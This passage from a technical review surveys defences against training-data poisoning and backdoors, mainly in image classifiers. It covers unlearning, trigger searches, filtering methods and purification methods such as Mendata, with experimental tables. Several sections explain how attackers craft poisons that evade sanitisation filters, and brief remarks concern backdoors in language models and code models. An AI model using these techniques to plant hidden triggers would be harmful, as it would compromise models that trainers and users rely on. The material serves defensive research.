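where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. For a model that never saw the noise, I averages zero over many images. For a model trained on the noisy images, the average is above zero, and perfect unlearning would bring it back. The researchers then tried to tell the noise used in training from fresh noise while wrongly flagging 1% of the fresh noise. Unlearning generally reduced their success by less than half.

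Some methods came closer to repairing general damage, where the poison was meant to lower the image classifier's accuracy on all pictures. The table shows the accuracy after ten passes through the data, a tenth of the original training.

| | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, not repaired | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued training on clean images | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
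| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on poisoned images only | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last layers reset and trained again | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisons | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| New model trained from scratch on clean images | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

A new model trained for the same ten passes beat every repaired one. This comparison favours retraining, because a network can learn CIFAR-10 fairly well in ten passes. A large language model retrained on a tenth of its original pretraining budget would probably not be competitive, but spending that much on unlearning would still be expensive.

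Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisons are hard to unlearn because they shift a model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more training steps than the budget allows. They found this larger shift in a simplified experiment in which they retrained only the last layer. In the abstract of the paper's latest version, from January 2026, they still conclude that unlearning methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

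### When nobody has found all the poison

A trainer will rarely have the complete list of poisoned examples, which makes unlearning harder but also makes retraining less reliable. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that if some poison is still in the data, the retrained model learns the backdoor again. A repair that generalises from the known poisons to the unknown ones could do better.

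Schoepf and Foster's method builds on selective synaptic dampening, which finds the parameters that matter much more for the examples to be forgotten than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. Their version is less sensitive to outliers. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the older version, and removed backdoors more effectively. This is the best argument for repairing models, though the trainer must already have found some examples of the backdoor.

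The results still vary a good deal. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on false labels and on backdoors, again with the poison already identified, and found that their effectiveness depended strongly on the type of attack and its settings. One method kept the model's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images but not when it had to remove 5,000. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) aims for a single method that handles many kinds of corrupted data. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues that covers work up to May 2026, lists verifiable forgetting as one direction for future research.

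Offering to remove data can create a weakness. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an adversary who adds two sets of examples that largely cancel each other out, so the trained model behaves normally. The adversary then asks the trainer to delete one set, as a person might under a privacy law. Once the trainer complies, the other set takes effect. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this, because the remaining poison is still in the data.

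### Searching for a trigger

A trainer who suspects a backdoor but knows none of the poisoned examples can search the model for a trigger. For each class in an image classifier, she can use the gradient to look for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any picture into that class. Most classes require a large patch. If a few pixels are enough for one class, that class probably has a backdoor, and she can train the model to ignore the patch.

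A search for triggers relies on assumptions about the attack. It can't find a targeted attack, which has no trigger, and a search for small patches may miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. In a language model with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, there are about 120 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens. The trainer also has to guess which behaviour the trigger sets off. A sudden switch to gibberish is easy to recognise, but a harmful command may appear only when the model is working as an agent.

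### Before training or afterwards?

Huang and colleagues argue for cleaning the data before training because training-time defences require trainers to change their procedure, tolerate only a tiny fraction of poison and often make the model less accurate. A curator only has to clean a dataset once, and everyone who later trains on it can keep their usual procedure. Voting requires every trainer to build the defence into each new model and do extra computation for every prediction. Repair happens only after the trainer has paid to train a compromised model. By then, other people may have fine-tuned that model, and a hidden property can survive in their versions.

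This argument is strongest when many people train on the same data and training is expensive. It doesn't apply to a customer who outsources training to a dishonest company, as in *BadNets*, or to someone who downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Both have to examine the model itself.

Cleaning also lacks the guarantees that voting and differential privacy provide. These guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples, and the methods that provide them can greatly reduce accuracy, but they hold even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. A cleaning method that works against every known attack may fail against one designed to evade it.

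Checking the result is also difficult, because only training can show whether a hidden property forms, and the outcome may differ between architectures or even between two runs. Huang and colleagues could test their cleaning because they had planted the poison themselves, knew every target and trained a new model for each trial. A curator doesn't know the attacker's secret and may never see the models that others train on her data.

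## Can a curator find the manipulated data and throw it out?

Filtering is the simplest way to clean a dataset before training. The curator scores how suspicious each example is and discards the worst. She can't do this by eye, because people miss most clean-label poison and a large dataset has too many images to inspect. Filters usually work on an image's features, because comparing raw pixels isn't enough. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied their filter directly to the pixels and found that the signal from the poison was too weak to detect.

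### Comparing an image with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents a filter against feature collision. The curator runs all the training images through a feature extractor. For each image, she finds the k images with the closest features, and she discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among these neighbours.

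A feature-collision poison looks like a frog but has nearly the same features as the target airplane, so its neighbours are mostly airplanes. Suppose the attacker has planted five such frogs and the filter checks each image's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10). At most four of a poisoned frog's neighbours are other poisons. If the other six are airplanes, they outnumber the poisons and the filter discards the frog. In general, k should be at least twice the number of poisons. The curator doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class. With a much larger k, a clean image's neighbours include so many images from other classes that the filter starts to discard clean data. If the target's class is rare, there may be too few airplanes to outnumber the poisons, so the researchers copy the images of small classes until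 all classes are the same size.

On CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. Against Zhu's attack, which surrounds the target with the features of several poisons, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which discards the images farthest from the average features of their class, removed 509 of Zhu's poisons but only 395 of the feature-collision poisons.

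These tests favoured the filter because Peri and colleagues used feature extractors trained on clean data. They also warn that the filter may work less well if the poisons don't cluster near the target. Gradient matching doesn't need to place poisons from one class among images of another in feature space. When Huang and colleagues applied the filter to their gradient-matching datasets, it reduced the targeted attack's successes from 17 of 20 trials to 3, and the backdoor's success rate on triggered images from 89% to 9.67%. It also lowered accuracy from about 92% to 86%.

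### Looking for a second group within a class

Other filters look for a group of images that stands apart from the rest of its class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the observation that a poisoned network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by its usual features, and a stop sign mislabelled as one by the features of a stop sign together with the yellow square.

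To find a group of manipulated examples, the curator trains a network on the untrusted data. For each label, she takes the features from the network's last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, a standard method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the curator has to judge whether they are far enough apart to be suspicious. The survey adds that examples with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, don't separate well from clean ones.

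Tran and colleagues use a direction instead of clusters. Let m be the average of the features f(x) in a class, and let v be the direction of length 1 along which these features vary most. The score of image xᵢ is

((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)²

A small group of images that differs consistently from the rest increases the variation along the line between the two groups. If the effect is large enough, v points roughly along this line and the poisoned images get the highest scores. The curator sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, discards 1.5 times that many images from every class, and trains a new network. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, she discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the dataset.

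Tran and colleagues prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores separate the two groups almost completely if the averages of the groups, μ₁ and μ₂, satisfy

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least √60, or about 7.7, standard deviations apart. The *Checkerboard* attack of 2026 needed only 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, or 0.4%, which raises the required distance to about 39 standard deviations. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

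In their own tests, Tran and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as 250 mislabelled images. The backdoors worked on about 90% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, their success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on computer code, where all the attacks in the study reached a success rate of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

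### Do these filters need wrong labels?

Huang and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for clean-label manipulation because the methods rely on poisoned images having incorrect labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) supports this view. Its poisons are correctly labelled, don't contain the trigger, and have features close to those of the clean images in their class. The paper reports a test of the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The filter was applied with the poisoned class already known and was set to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found no poisons. Random selection would have found about 17.

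But filters can sometimes find poisoned images even when their labels are correct. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared several filters on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of triggered images that the retrained network classified correctly in four of the paper's eight experiments. Without a backdoor, the share would be about 86%.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
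|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the dataset, wrong labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| 10%, correct labels, simpler attack | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% |

The spectral filter did better against the correctly labelled poison than against the mislabelled poison it was designed for. In another experiment with 1.5% wrong labels, it raised the figure from 50% to 78%, so the results vary a lot even for one kind of attack. Khaddaj and colleagues used their own implementation, which may also partly explain the difference from the original tests.

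The correctly labelled poisons in this comparison all contained the trigger, so the network could learn it as a shared feature. For detection, a shared trait that stands out in the features may therefore matter more than incorrect labels. Gradient-matching poisons share no such trigger.

### Looking for clean data instead

A curator can also look for a small subset that she can trust, rather than try to find all the poison. Many defences need such a subset as reference data, and *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) shows that popular defences are sensitive to even a little poison in it. The paper's method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. It searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. This is a bilevel problem, like the poisoner's,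 and Meta-Sift solves it approximately in two passes through the data, which take minutes.

The assumption that poisoned examples have a high loss is plausible for mislabelled images, because a model trained on clean data will have a high loss on a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. It is less obvious for a picture of a frog with faint noise that is labelled "frog". But an example with almost no loss also has almost no gradient, so a poison needs at least some loss to influence training. Difficult clean examples have a high loss too, and Meta-Sift avoids both these and the poisons by selecting only about 5% of the dataset.

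Huang and colleagues simulated detectors of different quality to see how clean the selected data would be. If a dataset has N clean images, a detector with recall r and precision q selects N × r clean images and

N × r × (1 − q)/q

manipulated ones. The simulation rounds fractions down. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets, N is 49,500, so a detector with a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 0.991 selects 44 poisoned images. Random selection would include 50, so such a detector is hardly better than none at all.

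The researchers also trained models on the selected images alone. The last column gives their accuracy when the precision was 0.998.

| Clean images kept | Poisoned images at precision 0.998 | Poisoned images at precision 0.991 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,237 | 2 | 11 | 32% |
| 2,475 | 4 | 22 | 43% |
| 4,950 | 9 | 44 | 56% |
| 9,900 | 19 | 89 | 72% |
| 14,850 | 29 | 134 | 81% |

A model trained on the full poisoned dataset had an accuracy of 92%. A curator who kept only a tenth of her data would lose 36 percentage points of accuracy. With a subset as small as the one Meta-Sift selects, she would lose nearly 50. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because every model trained for 40 passes through its data. A model with a tenth of the images therefore had only a tenth of the training steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the accuracy.

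### When a detector does worse than chance

Huang and colleagues also tested a real detector. They adapted the nearest-neighbour filter to rank the images in each class by how confidently their neighbours' labels predict their own, and to keep the same number of top-ranked images from every class. Against the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the 5,000 images it kept included about 85 poisoned ones, compared with about 50 expected from random selection. On TinyImageNet, it also kept more poisoned images than random selection would have.

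Huang and colleagues don't explain this result, but a detector of this kind selects typical images, and a poisoned image can look more typical than a clean one. Many clean photographs are unusual, such as one of a frog half hidden behind a leaf. If the poisons' features lie well inside their class, a detector that selects the most typical frogs will select poisoned images at a higher rate than clean ones. This would also explain why the spectral filter found fewer hidden-trigger poisons than random selection would.

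Poisons can also raise one another's scores. Suppose k is 5,000 and an average frog has 3,000 frogs among its neighbours, 300 of them poisoned. If the perturbations have something in common, a poisoned frog might have all 499 other poisons as neighbours. With the same 2,700 clean frogs nearby, its count would be about 3,200, higher than the average clean frog's.

How well filtering works depends on the manipulation. Against the backdoor, the 5,000 images that the same detector ranked as most trustworthy included about 29 poisoned ones, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The detector did much better against radioactive data. When Huang and colleagues marked 10% of the images in CIFAR-100, the top 5,000 included about 110 marked ones, compared with the 500 expected by chance. The marks shift an image's features in a random direction, which probably makes the image less typical of its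 class.

The number of remaining poisons doesn't fully determine the danger either. When the detector kept 4,000 images per class, about 404 of the 500 targeted poisons remained. But the attack succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials, and accuracy was still 89%. Perhaps the filter happened to remove the poisons that had the most effect. The curator can't tell which ones these are, because she doesn't know the target.

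### Poison made to pass the filter

All these tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade a filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied attackers who expect one. They used five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class by a different measure. The measures were a point's distance to the class average, its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, its loss, its position along the line between the class averages, and how poorly it fits the main directions of variation in the data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters.

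Researchers have designed attacks that get past these filters, partly by placing the poisoned points close together. If an attacker adds six copies of the same strange point, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, so a filter that removes points far from their nearest neighbours keeps all six. This doesn't work against a filter that measures the distance to the class average, because a few points barely move the average. Against such filters, the attacker uses the filter's rule to limit his choice to points that would pass.

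One of the attacks begins with the result that the attacker wants. He chooses decoy parameters θ° with which the model makes many errors on new data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. Training will settle on θ° if the gradients balance there. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the condition is

(sum of the clean examples' gradients at θ°) + (sum of the poisons' gradients at θ°) = 0

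The attacker knows the clean examples, so he only has to find poisoned examples that supply the missing gradient and pass the curator's data filters. On a set of emails, this attack took 27 seconds to raise a spam filter's error to 17%, while another of the researchers' attacks needed almost five hours.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" showed that adding 3% poisoned data could raise the error from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite filters meant to remove it. The attacker could choose poisoned examples that fitted decoy parameters, a guess at what the poisoned model would learn, so the examples didn't need to have a high loss under that model. A defender who discards only the examples with the highest loss would miss them.

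This attacker had an easier task than someone poisoning images. The models were linear classifiers with two classes, and he knew the training data, the test data and the defence. He wanted to cause general damage, and he could add almost any combination of word counts, including ones a human reader would find odd. A poisoner of images has to predict the features computed by a network he may not know, and he can change each pixel only slightly. Even so, the experiments suggest that poison can be harmful without being unusual. Filters of this kind are good at finding independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate his poisons.

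### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues object more fundamentally that a planted backdoor trigger can look like a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to classify other things in hats as cats, but an honest dataset could also contain cats in hats. Natural features can also act like triggers. Nobody tampered with ImageNet's tennis balls, yet adding one to a picture can make a model classify the picture as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers makes a model more likely to classify an image as "deer".

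If a dataset contains photos of cats in hats, a filter that uses only the images and labels can't distinguish hats added by an attacker from hats added by cat owners. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender can't detect backdoors without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) identified triggers that work on ordinary models and tested whether activation clustering could recognise sets of images that contained them. The method rated many sets of entirely clean images as more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

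The argument rules out a filter that works against every attack on every dataset. It leaves room for filters that make assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues examine several:

| Assumption | Method that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have clearly different features | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker keeps the features close together |
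| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | Searches for small triggers | The attacker uses a hat |
| Training on poisoned images doesn't help the model classify clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Some clean-label poison does help |
| Common features are enough to classify well | Voting, as in Levine and Feizi's defence | Many useful features are rare |

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how well models classify images with a certain feature, on average, if k other images with this feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature is

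s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more such image. A backdoor must have considerable strength at some k, because a clean model doesn't respond to the trigger and a poisoned one does. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, so the researchers see no reason to flag the trigger first.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and calculated how much including one image in the training data improves the classification of another. They then searched for a group of images with unusually strong effects on one another's classification. If the assumption holds by a sufficient margin and the estimates are accurate, the exact solution is the set of poisoned images. Finding it would take too long, so they used an approximate search and usually discarded the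 10% of images with the highest scores. In all eight experiments, the retrained models classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly. Inverse self-paced learning did about as well or slightly better in most of them but reached only 71% in one.

The assumption failed at first in one experiment because there was too much poison. With 5% of the dataset mislabelled, half of the poison was enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding another poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by training on 30% of the data instead of half. But a curator who doesn't know how much poison there is wouldn't know what share to use, and few could afford to train 100,000 models to clean one dataset. The method also detects a feature that many images share, so it isn't clear that it would find a targeted attack.

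Newer proofs of undetectability concern a different threat. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors planted by the model's creator, who doesn't need to leave a trace in the training data.

Information from outside the dataset can help when a curator can't detect poison from the pixels alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that her employees could produce the reference data. She would then know these images are clean without having to recognise poison, but they would have to resemble the web images closely enough to serve as a standard. A few thousand such images are too few to train a good model, but she may be able to use them to alter the remaining images instead of throwing them out.

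## How does purification remove a hidden property and keep the data useful?

A curator who purifies a dataset keeps every image but alters its pixels to destroy anything a contributor may have hidden in them. The easiest way is to add a random number to each pixel value. This requires no clean data, and she doesn't have to find the poison first.

### Random noise and friendly noise

At first sight, random noise shouldn't help much against a coordinated perturbation. The noise largely cancels out in a weighted sum of pixel values, so almost all of the perturbation's effect would remain.

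But gradient matching is more fragile than a weighted sum. To give a correctly labelled frog nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled airplane, the poisoner has to find an unusual spot close to the original picture, where the loss is high and changes abruptly. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, found such spots when they plotted the loss around poisoned images. A small further change moves the image off the spot, so its gradient no longer matches the airplane's.

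Noise also hides details that the model should learn. Liu and colleagues therefore look for friendly noise, the largest change to an image that leaves a model's predictions about the same. For each image x, they choose the noise ε that minimises

D(F(x + ε; θ) ‖ F(x; θ)) − λ‖ε‖

and allow no pixel value to change by more than a fixed bound. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. If the model gives "frog" 90% and "cat" 10% without the noise, and 80% and 20% with it, then

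D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

At 50% each, D would be about 0.51. The second term rewards large noise. The search adds as much noise as the bound allows in the parts of the picture where the predictions hardly depend on the pixels, and very little elsewhere.

The predictions come from a model that has trained on the untrusted data for only about five passes. By then it can tell the classes apart fairly well, but the poison hasn't yet taken effect. In the full method, the trainer also adds fresh random noise to every image at every training step. Liu and colleagues tested both parts on 20 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, with a perturbation bound of 16/255.

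| Noise, on a scale from 0 to 255 | Successful attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% |
| Friendly noise only, size 32 | 10% | 91.73% |
| Fresh Gaussian noise only, size 32 | 0% | 89.46% |
| Fresh uniform noise only, size 32 | 0% | 91.61% |
| Friendly noise and fresh Gaussian noise, size 16 each | 0% | 91.50% |
| Friendly noise and fresh uniform noise, size 16 each | 5% | 91.91% |

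The combination preserved more accuracy than Gaussian noise alone, but uniform noise alone did about as well as the combination, so the carefully chosen part wasn't essential in this test. The differences in attack success between the last four rows could be chance, since one success in 20 is 5%. The full method was weaker against the backdoor of Souri and colleagues, lowering the success rate from 83% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the type of fresh noise.

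Only the trainer can add fresh noise at every step, so a curator who hands over a finished dataset has to add it once, beforehand. Huang and colleagues tested one-time noise on their own poisoned datasets, leaving part of each untouched as reference data. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered the targeted attack's successes from 17 in 20 trials to between 1 and 5, depending on the set-up, and friendly noise did no better. Both left the backdoor working on about 30–42% of triggered images, and accuracy was around 90–91%. On TinyImageNet, neither kind of noise had much effect, and the targeted attack still succeeded in at least 15 of 20 trials.

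Huang and colleagues think friendly noise has a built-in weakness because it preserves the predictions of a model trained on the manipulated data, while the trainer will train a different model on the purified data. Their own method, Mendata, uses an outside standard instead of that first model's predictions.

### Moving images towards the reference data

The curator divides her dataset into reference data, which are mostly clean, and untrusted data x₁, …, xₙ, which are all the rest. She also needs a feature extractor f. In the experiments, this was a ResNet-18 that had trained on ImageNet. Mendata looks for changes δ₁, …, δₙ to the untrusted images that minimise

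W(P, R) + λ × (‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²)

where P is the distribution of the features of the changed images, R is the distribution of the features of the reference images, and W measures the distance between them. The first term is meant to remove the hidden property, and the second is meant to keep the data useful.

A model trained only on the reference data is unlikely to have the hidden property, because that data contains little or no poison. Huang and colleagues reason that a dataset with similar features is also unlikely to produce it. Their argument is plausible but unproven, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

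W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of earth, W would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the shape of the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. For two sets with the same number of images, W is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching the images one-to-one across the sets.

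Suppose there is only one feature. The reference images have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the untrusted images have 0, 1 and 5. The best pairing matches 0 with 0, 1 with 1, and 5 with 2, so

W = (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1

If the curator changes the third image so that its feature moves from 5 to 3, the distance falls to (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3.

With hundreds of features and tens of thousands of images, finding the best pairing takes too long. Mendata therefore uses a second way of writing the same distance, known as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

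W(P, R) = the maximum, over all permitted functions h, of (average of h over P) − (average of h over R)

The permitted functions, called 1-Lipschitz, are those whose value never changes by more than the distance their input moves. In the example, h(v) = v is permitted and gives (0 + 1 + 5)/3 − (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, the same result as before. After the move from 5 to 3, it gives 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. Without the restriction, h(v) = 10v would give ten times as much, and there would be no maximum.

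The function h tends to give the highest values to the images furthest from the reference data, so it also shows which images to change. Mendata uses a small two-layer network as h and alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the curator leaves the images as they are and trains h to make the difference between the two averages as large as possible. She draws batches of 256 images from each set. To keep h roughly within the permitted functions, she adds the penalty

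10 × (‖∇h(v)‖ − 1)²

at random points v between the features of an untrusted image and those of a reference image. ∇h(v) is the gradient of h, so the penalty is zero where h changes at a rate of exactly 1. She stops when the difference has settled to within 1% of its recent average.

In the second step, she keeps h fixed and picks the untrusted images with the highest values of h (the top 5% for CIFAR-10). She changes the pixels of each image by one gradient step to lower h(f(x + δ)) plus the size penalty, then returns to the first step.

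She has to retrain h because a function that measured the distance correctly before a change may not measure it correctly afterwards. In the example, suppose she had moved the image at 0 to −2 and left the one at 5 alone. The true distance would have risen to (2 + 0 + 3)/3 = 5/3, but the difference measured by h(v) = v would have fallen from 1 to 1/3. A retrained h, such as h(v) = |v − 1|, would detect the increase.

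In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the term of the objective that keeps the changes small. They relied instead on early stopping, with at most 30 rounds of the two steps. Each round changed 5% of the images, so each image was changed at most 1.5 times on average, and images that never reached the top 5% stayed as they were. After the last round, they doubled all the changes to make the removal more thorough.

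How much the images change depends on settings such as the number of rounds and the size of each step. The step size was five times as large for TinyImageNet as for CIFAR-10. The researchers could check their settings against attacks they had planted, but a curator would have to choose settings without knowing whether the data contain any poison.

Another limitation is that h receives features but no labels. Mendata compares the untrusted images with the reference images of all classes together, so it could in principle move an image of an unusual frog closer to the cat images. Accuracy stayed high, so the small number of changes probably prevents this in most cases.

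### Results with a clean reference

Huang and colleagues first gave Mendata 4,950 clean images, a tenth of the clean data in CIFAR-10, and compared it with five other defences. One was the nearest-neighbour filter, and the other four change the training process. EPIC drops images with isolated gradients. FrienB is the full friendly-noise method, including random noise at every step. ASD starts with ten clean images per class, gradually adds images with a low loss, and ignores the labels of the rest. CBD deliberately trains a backdoored model for five passes, then trains a second model whose features share as little as possible with those of the first.

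| Defence | Accuracy, targeted attack | Successful trials | Accuracy, backdoor | Triggered images given the adversary's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.97% | 17 of 20 | 91.93% | 89.47% |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 86.36% | 3 of 20 | 86.30% | 9.67% |
| EPIC | 88.42% | 5 of 20 | 88.43% | 16.12% |
| FrienB | 88.49% | 0 of 20 | 87.77% | 12.87% |
| ASD | 78.75% | 2 of 20 | 79.03% | 17.56% |
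| CBD | 92.84% | 17 of 20 | 92.78% | 86.70% |
| Mendata | 91.44% | 0 of 20 | 91.30% | 2.76% |

Mendata lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, while every other defence that had any real effect lowered it by at least three. The backdoor also succeeded least often against Mendata. For the targeted attack, the differences between 0, 2 and 3 successes in 20 trials could easily be due to chance.

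Mendata had an important advantage in this comparison because it had 4,950 images known to be clean, while ASD had 100 and the filter, EPIC and FrienB had none. The researchers also note that ASD and CBD had been shown to work against backdoors with wrong labels, which is a different problem. EPIC's own developers reported no successful attacks in 20 trials in a similar set-up, with 89% accuracy, so its result here may be partly due to the settings.

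Fewer clean images might be enough. With only 1,237, about 124 per class, the targeted attack again failed in all 20 trials, and accuracy was 90.6%. A curator's employees could plausibly photograph or check that many images. On TinyImageNet, with a tenth of the clean data as reference, the targeted attack succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, compared with 16 for random noise and 15 for friendly noise at about the same accuracy. The backdoor worked on 3.9% of triggered images, compared with 66% for random noise and 68% for friendly noise.

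### When the reference contains poison

A curator who selects her reference data from the untrusted dataset will probably include some poison. Huang and colleagues used their simulated detectors to measure how much harm this does. The accuracy in the table comes from the runs with the targeted attack.

| Clean images in the reference | Poisoned images in the reference | Accuracy | Targeted attack | Backdoor |
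|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 | 0 | 91.44% | 0 of 20 | 2.76% |
| 4,950 | 9 | 91.32% | 0 of 20 | 5.03% |
| 4,950 | 44 | 91.47% | 2 of 20 | 7.48% |
| 14,850 | 0 | 91.96% | 0 of 20 | 2.59% |
| 14,850 | 29 | 92.03% | 1 of 20 | 5.70% |
| 14,850 | 134 | 92.02% | 7 of 20 | 31.94% |

The last row has a precision of 0.991 and a recall of 0.3, which is hardly better than picking images at random. A larger reference set improved accuracy slightly, but did harm when it also contained more poisoned data. For a curator who doubts the detector, a small, clean reference set is therefore a better choice than a large one that may contain poison.

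Poison in the reference data can do harm in two ways. It makes the standard less reliable, so Mendata is less likely to change similar poisoned images elsewhere. The poisoned reference images also enter the final training set unaltered, because Mendata changes only the untrusted part. The unaltered images probably don't explain the whole increase. When the researchers trained a model on the reference data from the last row alone, which includes the same 134 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on only 5% of triggered images. That model was trained for fewer steps, though, so the two effects are hard to separate.

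Unaltered poison could matter much more with newer attacks. The *Checkerboard* backdoor can work with a single poisoned image, and purification wouldn't alter that image if it ended up in the reference data. The researchers tested Mendata on two attacks, both of which use gradient matching and needed hundreds of poisoned images.

When the researchers used a real detector, their adapted nearest-neighbour filter, the results depended on the attack. They adjusted the random noise so that accuracy with it came as close as possible to accuracy with Mendata. The table gives accuracy and backdoor success on CIFAR-10.

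| Images kept as reference | Reference only | Random noise on the rest | Mendata on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1%, backdoor 6.3% | 86.6%, backdoor 4.2% | 86.3%, backdoor 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 77.8%, backdoor 4.7% | 88.5%, backdoor 25.1% | 88.2%, backdoor 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 84.2%, backdoor 4.3% | 89.1%, backdoor 30.6% | 89.6%, backdoor 5.0% |
| 40,000 | 89.0%, backdoor 13.4% | 90.4%, backdoor 39.1% | 90.8%, backdoor 8.4% |

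Mendata clearly did better than noise except when the reference set was small. Its accuracy was lower in those cases, and noise heavy enough to reduce accuracy to the same level also stopped the backdoor. The first and last columns show the benefit of purifying images instead of discarding them. With 30,000 reference images, purifying the other 20,000 raised accuracy from 84% to almost 90% and hardly changed the backdoor's effect.

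Mendata had no advantage over noise against the targeted attack on CIFAR-10. Mendata, random noise and friendly noise each reduced the attack to 0 successes in 20 trials with up to 30,000 reference images, and to 3 with 40,000. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which selected more poisoned images than random selection would have. But the detector also did this on TinyImageNet, where Mendata did far better than noise. With 10,000 reference images, the attack succeeded in 1 of 20 trials after Mendata, 9 after random noise and 11 after friendly noise. A simpler explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that noise already stopped the attack at these levels of accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

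The real detector also reduced accuracy. With a reference of 5,000 images, Mendata reached 86.3%, compared with more than 91% when the researchers drew about as many images at random. If Mendata moves the other images towards the typical ones that this detector tends to select, the dataset probably loses some of the variety that a model needs to learn.

### An attacker who prepares for the purification

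Mendata changes an image only if its features stand out from the reference data. An attacker might exploit this by using smaller perturbations, so that the images stand out less. Huang and colleagues tested this by lowering the limit on the attacker's perturbations in steps from 16/255 to 4/255, again using 4,950 clean CIFAR-10 images as the reference data.

| Bound | Targeted attack, untreated | Targeted attack, purified | Backdoor, untreated | Backdoor, purified |
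|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 89.47% | 2.76% |
| 12 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 59.54% | 3.37% |
| 8 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 36.01% | 8.41% |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6.97% | 3.50% |

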